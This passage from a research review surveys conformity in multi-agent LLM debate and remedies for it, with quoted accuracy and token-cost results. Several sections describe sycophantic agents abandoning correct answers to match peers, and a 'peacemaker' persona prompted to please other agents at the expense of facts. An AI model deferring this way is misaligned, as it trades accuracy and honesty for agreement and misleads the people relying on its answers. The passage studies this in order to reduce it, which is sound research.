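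| What the synthesiser reads | One wrong answer and one review | Several complete reasoning traces |
| Starting point | Always an error | Both right and wrong answers |
| What counts as success | The planted identifier is gone | The final answer is correct |

The most important difference is probably what the synthesiser reads. If it reads several full attempts, it can compare their steps and recalculate the ones that conflict. A planted identifier needn't follow from any reasoning, so there may be no faulty step to find, and the synthesiser has to decide whether to believe the first agent or the auditor. This situation is closer to the conformity experiments, in which an agent sees a peer's claim but has little with which to check it.

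The measures also count different things. Shehata and Li's synthesiser could remove the planted identifier and still answer the question wrongly. Their experiment can't show how often a synthesiser turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because every run began with an error.

The disagreement may be partly due to which models were used. When both the auditor and the synthesiser were Claude, the final answer dropped Gemini's planted error in 75% to 91% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Even in Shehata and Li's experiment, a synthesiser that tended to accept corrections could usually recover from an error if it was given a clear correction.

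A direct test would use one synthesiser and separately vary whether the error is planted or natural and whether the synthesiser reads full traces or only answers and short reviews. It would score every final answer for correctness and include questions that the agents got right. It would also need a condition in which the synthesiser solves each problem alone with the same number of tokens, because a capable synthesiser may correct a unanimous mistake by working out the answer again, without any help from the agents' traces.

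## Reducing harmful deference without losing corrections

Agents that ignore their peers miss corrections, so a test that counts only the right answers agents keep can overstate the benefit of telling them to resist peers. A remedy has to prevent more harmful adoptions of peers' answers than beneficial ones, and make the system's final answers more accurate for the same budget.

Suppose 20% of agents with the right answer switch to a peer's wrong one, 30% of agents with the wrong answer switch to a peer's right one, and a remedy halves both rates. The table shows the effect on 100 agents.

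| Right at the start | Right after the exchange, no remedy | Right after the exchange, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 75 |

When 60 of the 100 agents start with the right answer, 12 of them switch to a wrong answer during the exchange and 12 others switch to the right one. The remedy cuts both numbers to six, so accuracy stays the same. It lowers accuracy when fewer than 60 agents start right and raises it when more than 60 do.

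More generally, let *s* be the share of right agents among those who could make either kind of adoption. If a remedy lowers the harmful rate by Δ*h* and the beneficial rate by Δ*b*, these agents become more accurate only if

*s*Δ*h* > (1 − *s*)Δ*b*.

Even then, the vote may not change, as in several experiments above, so the final answer should be tested separately against a baseline with the same budget.

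### Instructions to hold firm

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo measured how often 23 open-weight models resisted wrong answers from a group and how often they accepted correct ones. Each model first answered alone. If its answer was right, it then faced a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. If its answer was wrong, the group unanimously gave the right one. The table shows how much each remedy changed the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected, in percentage points.

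| Remedy | MMLU: right answers kept | MMLU: wrong answers corrected | GPQA: right answers kept | GPQA: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Restate the question | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Give the model a self-reliant persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Ask it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
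| Ask it to switch only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the last instruction themselves to improve both columns, but it failed in the same way as the others. On each dataset, the results for the five remedies and the condition without a remedy lie close to a single downward-sloping line. This is probably because the model can't distinguish confident peers that are wrong from confident peers that are right, so an instruction that reduces its deference to wrong peers also reduces its deference to right ones.

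By the inequality above, asking agents to reflect helps on MMLU only if more than 66% of those facing such a group are right. That may be rare. In the lease example, each agent was independently right 70% of the time, but an agent whose two peers both disagreed with it had only a 30% chance of being right.

### Recording answers before the exchange

A system can collect every agent's answer before any agent reads a peer's. This requires no extra calls in a debate, where agents already answer separately, but it adds one call per agent in a chain. Agents can still change their answers later, so the benefit comes from keeping the original answers available. The system can then vote on them or show them to a synthesiser alongside the revised ones.

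With the recorded answers, a system can also skip the exchange. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents revising in isolation did at least as well as debating agents and used less than half the tokens, so any repaired debate has to outperform isolated revision.

Hu suggests having an agent record its answer and what would justify changing it before it sees its peers' answers. A later check looks for changes that don't meet that standard. In a first audit on science questions, the check found some harmful changes that a classifier reading the agents' explanations had missed. Hu calls the result preliminary and says people still need to validate it.

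### Hiding who wrote each answer

Removing titles, group names and safety credentials is easy, and the experiments on those labels suggest that it reduces misplaced trust. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) went further and hid which answer was the agent's own. A standard debate prompt introduces one answer as "your most recent opinion" and the others as those of other agents. Their version lists all the answers as agents' opinions, in random order.

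They measured conformity as the share of disagreements in which an agent took its peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it kept its own. To explain the gap between them, they extended the urn model of debate. An agent now adds *w*<sub>peer</sub> balls for its peer's answer and *w*<sub>own</sub> for its own, instead of one for each. If the urn already held *a*<sub>peer</sub> and *a*<sub>own</sub> balls for those answers, and holds *S* in total afterwards, conformity minus obstinacy is

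(*a*<sub>peer</sub> − *a*<sub>own</sub> + *w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)/*S*.

Copies of one model have, on average, no difference in prior belief. If the labels showing which answer is its own are hidden, an agent also has no basis for weighting the answers unequally. It should then keep its own answer about as often as it takes its peer's, and this was often the case. With labels shown, Qwen2.5-32B took its single peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on professional medicine questions and kept its own in 19.2%. With the labels hidden, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Across five models and four benchmarks, the labels shifted agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 cases.

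For the same model and questions, hiding the labels reduced harmful adoption by 64.3% and beneficial adoption by only 14.9%. This passes the first half of the test, and on most other benchmarks harmful adoption also fell by a larger proportion than beneficial adoption. Yet task accuracy stayed largely unchanged in the three models that Choi and colleagues checked. One reason may be that agents rarely disagreed. The published rates for Qwen2.5-32B in medicine are all multiples of 1/125, which suggests about 125 disagreements among 1,360 answers, too few for better handling of them to raise overall accuracy by much.

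Hiding authorship could also hide useful expertise. When the agents had personas, anonymity reduced conformity to a "doctor" and to a general assistant by a third each. But the two personas were about equally accurate on the medical questions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one agent actually knows more.

### Mixing agreeable and independent agents

Another proposal is to control how agreeable each agent is. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy in a debate as agreeing excessively, so that an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned task. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident answer without assessing it.

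They use three measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate starts from cases in which the agents disagree and at least one is right, and gives the share that don't end with everyone right.
- The negative agreement rate is meant to show how often an agent gives up a right answer during a disagreement, although the published formula tracks whether the whole group has lost it.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 to 100 by GPT-5-mini, where 0 means independent reasoning and 100 means a pure echo of the other agents.

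The first measure, the collapse rate, counts a case as a collapse even if two of three agents finish with the right answer and a majority vote would succeed. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 81.7% without a judge and 41.3% with one. These figures count different kinds of failure, because a judge always returns a single answer and so can't leave a disagreement unresolved.

In debates on CommonsenseQA, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score correlated at 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents lose right answers mainly by agreeing superficially. However, they instructed GPT-5-mini to look for answers changed to match other agents, so the two measures partly record the same event.

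The debates used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and lasted five rounds. The next table shows accuracy in percent before any persona control. The single-agent figure is for the better model in the group, and the judge was always Qwen.

| Debaters | MMLU-Pro: one agent | MMLU-Pro: debate | MMLU-Pro: debate with judge | CommonsenseQA: one agent | CommonsenseQA: debate | CommonsenseQA: debate with judge |
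|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| One of each | 66.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Three Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 86.4 |

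Yao and colleagues gave each debater one of eight prompts. They instructed the "troublemaker" (level 1) to put accuracy first, even if that meant disagreeing, and the "peacemaker" (level 8) to try to please the other agents, even at the expense of the facts. They didn't instruct the troublemaker to oppose anyone, so the experiment mixes agreeable agents with independent ones rather than contrary ones.

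Pairs of peacemakers did badly, and the best and worst persona combinations for Llama and Qwen were 5.9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Gains over no persona were much smaller. On CommonsenseQA, 45 combinations for two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without personas. For Qwen with Llama, 81 combinations scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0%. That gain of about one point could easily be luck, because the best of the 81 settings was chosen on the same questions that produced its score. All of these pairs also did worse than Qwen alone.

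Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemaker and troublemaker agents. Their results support this in some groups, including one made up of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent, but when one Qwen agent was paired with one Llama agent on CommonsenseQA, making both troublemakers worked best. Changing the judge's persona made little difference. A safer recommendation is to avoid prompts that encourage agreement and to end the discussion early, since sycophancy scores rose in later rounds.

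Another problem with assigning an agent to disagree is that the developer can't ensure its answer will be correct. Adding a different wrong answer barely helped the models tested by Hussain and Nielbo, but putting one correct peer in an otherwise wrong group lowered harmful adoption on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%.

### Choosing peers by confidence

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCAT*, use confidence to decide which agents should talk to each other. Their method needs no training.

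1. The agents answer separately. Each one's confidence is the average probability that its model gave to the tokens it wrote.
2. The system groups agents that gave the same answer and makes the most confident agent in each group its leader.
3. It estimates how useful each leader's message would be to each other leader, and drops the least useful messages.
4. The leaders read the remaining messages and revise their answers, while the other agents keep theirs.
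5. After the last round, a synthesiser reads all the agents' answers and writes the final one.

For a reader with confidence *c*<sub>r</sub> and a source with confidence *c*<sub>s</sub> that gives an entirely different answer, the estimated benefit is

4*c*<sub>r</sub>(1 − *c*<sub>r</sub>)*c*<sub>s</sub> − α(1 + 2*c*<sub>r</sub>)/(2 + 2*c*<sub>r</sub> + 2*c*<sub>s</sub>) + α(1 − *c*<sub>r</sub>),

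with α set to 0.2. The first term is largest when the reader is 50% confident. The second allows for the reader's tendency to stick to its answer, and the third for its openness to new information. A message from a source with confidence 0.9 scores 0.86 if the reader's confidence is 0.6, but only 0.08 if it is 0.95. Messages therefore flow mainly from sure agents to unsure ones. Since each answer has only one leader, a large majority also has only one voice in the exchange.

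The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, followed by the average time taken.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 58.9%, 6 s | 74.8%, 8 s | 85.2%, 24 s |
| Vote over independent answers | 62.7%, 25 s | 85.1%, 30 s | 87.0%, 91 s |
| Full debate | 65.4%, 94 s | 85.3%, 60 s | 86.5%, 170 s |
| CONCAT | 65.0%, 42 s | 86.0%, 30 s | 85.8%, 99 s |

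CONCAT is a faster way to run a debate. Compared with a vote, it is more accurate but slower on the smallest model, slightly more accurate in the same time on the middle one, and less accurate and slower on the largest. Ma and colleagues rank multi-agent methods by accuracy divided by time. This ratio isn't a good guide to overall value, because a single call scores higher on it than everything else in the table.

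Using confidence to choose which messages to drop adds little. On Qwen2.5-14B, dropping messages at random gave 85.8%, compared with 86.0% for the full method. Choosing the leaders at random as well gave 84.7%.

Ma and colleagues also report that a confident, disagreeing source predicts which exchanges will correct an error, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. But the negative cases include every exchange that left the answer unchanged. A confident, disagreeing source makes both corrections and harmful changes more likely, so this result doesn't show that confidence can be used to distinguish corrections from harmful changes.

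### Can a model tell which changes to block?

Recognizing a harmful change of answer requires knowing that the first answer was right, as explained in the section on measurement. Hu tested whether a signal inside or around the model could block harmful changes while letting beneficial ones through.

A filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of harmful answer changes, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, no better than the model's knowledge of its own accuracy. Combining three confidence signals was slightly worse on average than using the best one alone. Taking more samples didn't help, and a classifier that read the model's stated reasons for changing scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

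Hu also shifted the models' activations along the direction that best separated right from wrong first answers. At moderate strengths, this changed how often models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions increased or decreased together.

One extreme steering setting looks more promising than Hu allows. In Qwen2.5-3B, it cut harmful changes from 96% to about 34% and beneficial ones from 98% to about 68%. Hu rejects it as a way to limit harmful deference because it also blocks beneficial changes. By the test used here, it would still raise accuracy whenever more than about a third of the agents started right. This illustrates that an imperfect filter can be useful, but the result comes from a single small model under an unusual intervention and needs repeating.

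Imperfect filters are less adequate when most agents in a group start with wrong answers. In simulated groups answering TruthfulQA questions, those that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while those that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Growing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, and groups of different models scored below their best member. Hu estimates that a brake would need a signal with an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent these failures, but the best signal reached 0.89.

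Hu found that a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one. Qu and colleagues found that mixed panels corrected fewer wrong answers than unanimous right ones, but mixed panels also help keep agents from uniting behind the same mistake. In Qu's experiment, agents changed 56.8% of their wrong answers to the group's wrong answer when all the peers agreed on one, and changed 20.7% to another wrong answer when the peers were mixed. A system can avoid creating false unanimity by passing on the minority answers along with the majority's.

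### Checking claims against evidence

Hu concludes that agents need information from outside the exchange, such as a calculation, a retrieved document or the output of a program, and so do Hussain and Nielbo. Suppose an agent may adopt a peer's answer only if a check supports it, and the check supports 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In the earlier example with 60 right agents, losses fall from 12 to 1.2 while corrections fall only from 12 to 10.8, so accuracy rises from 60% to almost 70%.

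Reasoning before answering can act as such a check when the model can derive the answer. On 20 MMLU subjects in mathematics and the physical sciences, the share of right answers kept rose by 7.2 percentage points with reasoning, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 9.6. Reasoning had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools and retrieval to help more widely, but they haven't tested this.

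A check covers only part of most problems. In the desks example, a calculator would catch E's faulty addition, but only the supplier's terms can settle whether the discount applies to delivery. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) proposes making agents look for the specific step to check. In its system, TrueMAD, one agent writes advice to a particular peer about that peer's response, instead of every agent seeing the same pool of answers. The advice is more informative than another vote, but the model writing it may share the peer's mistake. A tool or document is more independent. To find out whether the other agents add anything, a developer should give the same tool to a single agent.

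### Training agents or their connections

Training could teach agents to judge their peers instead of resisting all of them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train models to recognize reliable peers and extract useful information from them. It cites a benchmark, KAIROS, on which current models struggled to do this even when they had interacted with those peers before.

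In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) leave the language models unchanged and train two small controllers. One selects which peers each agent reads, and the other sets how random each agent's output is. The controllers take as input how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and receive a reward when the final answer is correct. The researchers train the system, called DEAR, on GSM8K for mathematics and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for question answering. The table shows its results with Qwen3-8B, averaged over four test sets in each area.

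| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: tokens per task | Question answering: accuracy | Question answering: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 62.3% | 1,500 | 61.7% | 800 |
| Vote among the agents | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR did better than a vote over 16 answers while using fewer tokens, not counting training. This is the best result at equal token use among the remedies covered here. The gains came from unseen datasets, because accuracy on the two training datasets was already above 90%. On GSM-Hard, DEAR scored 73.5% and the 16-answer vote 60.3%, and on GPQA Diamond they scored 52.0% and 40.7%. They tied on a set of competition problems. The unseen datasets covered the same broad kinds of task as the training data,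 so the results don't show that controllers trained on mathematics would work on tasks such as software design.

Wu and colleagues also trained DEAR for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it beat three other debate methods. They didn't compare it with a vote on those models.

The agents in these debates could meet both right and wrong peers, and the reward discourages a controller from cutting off a peer who would have supplied the right answer. But Wu and colleagues report only accuracy and token use, not harmful and beneficial adoption. Accuracy fell when they removed either controller, so some of the gain may come from better control of randomness rather than less conformity. Giving the independent agents the same control of randomness before they vote would separate the two effects.
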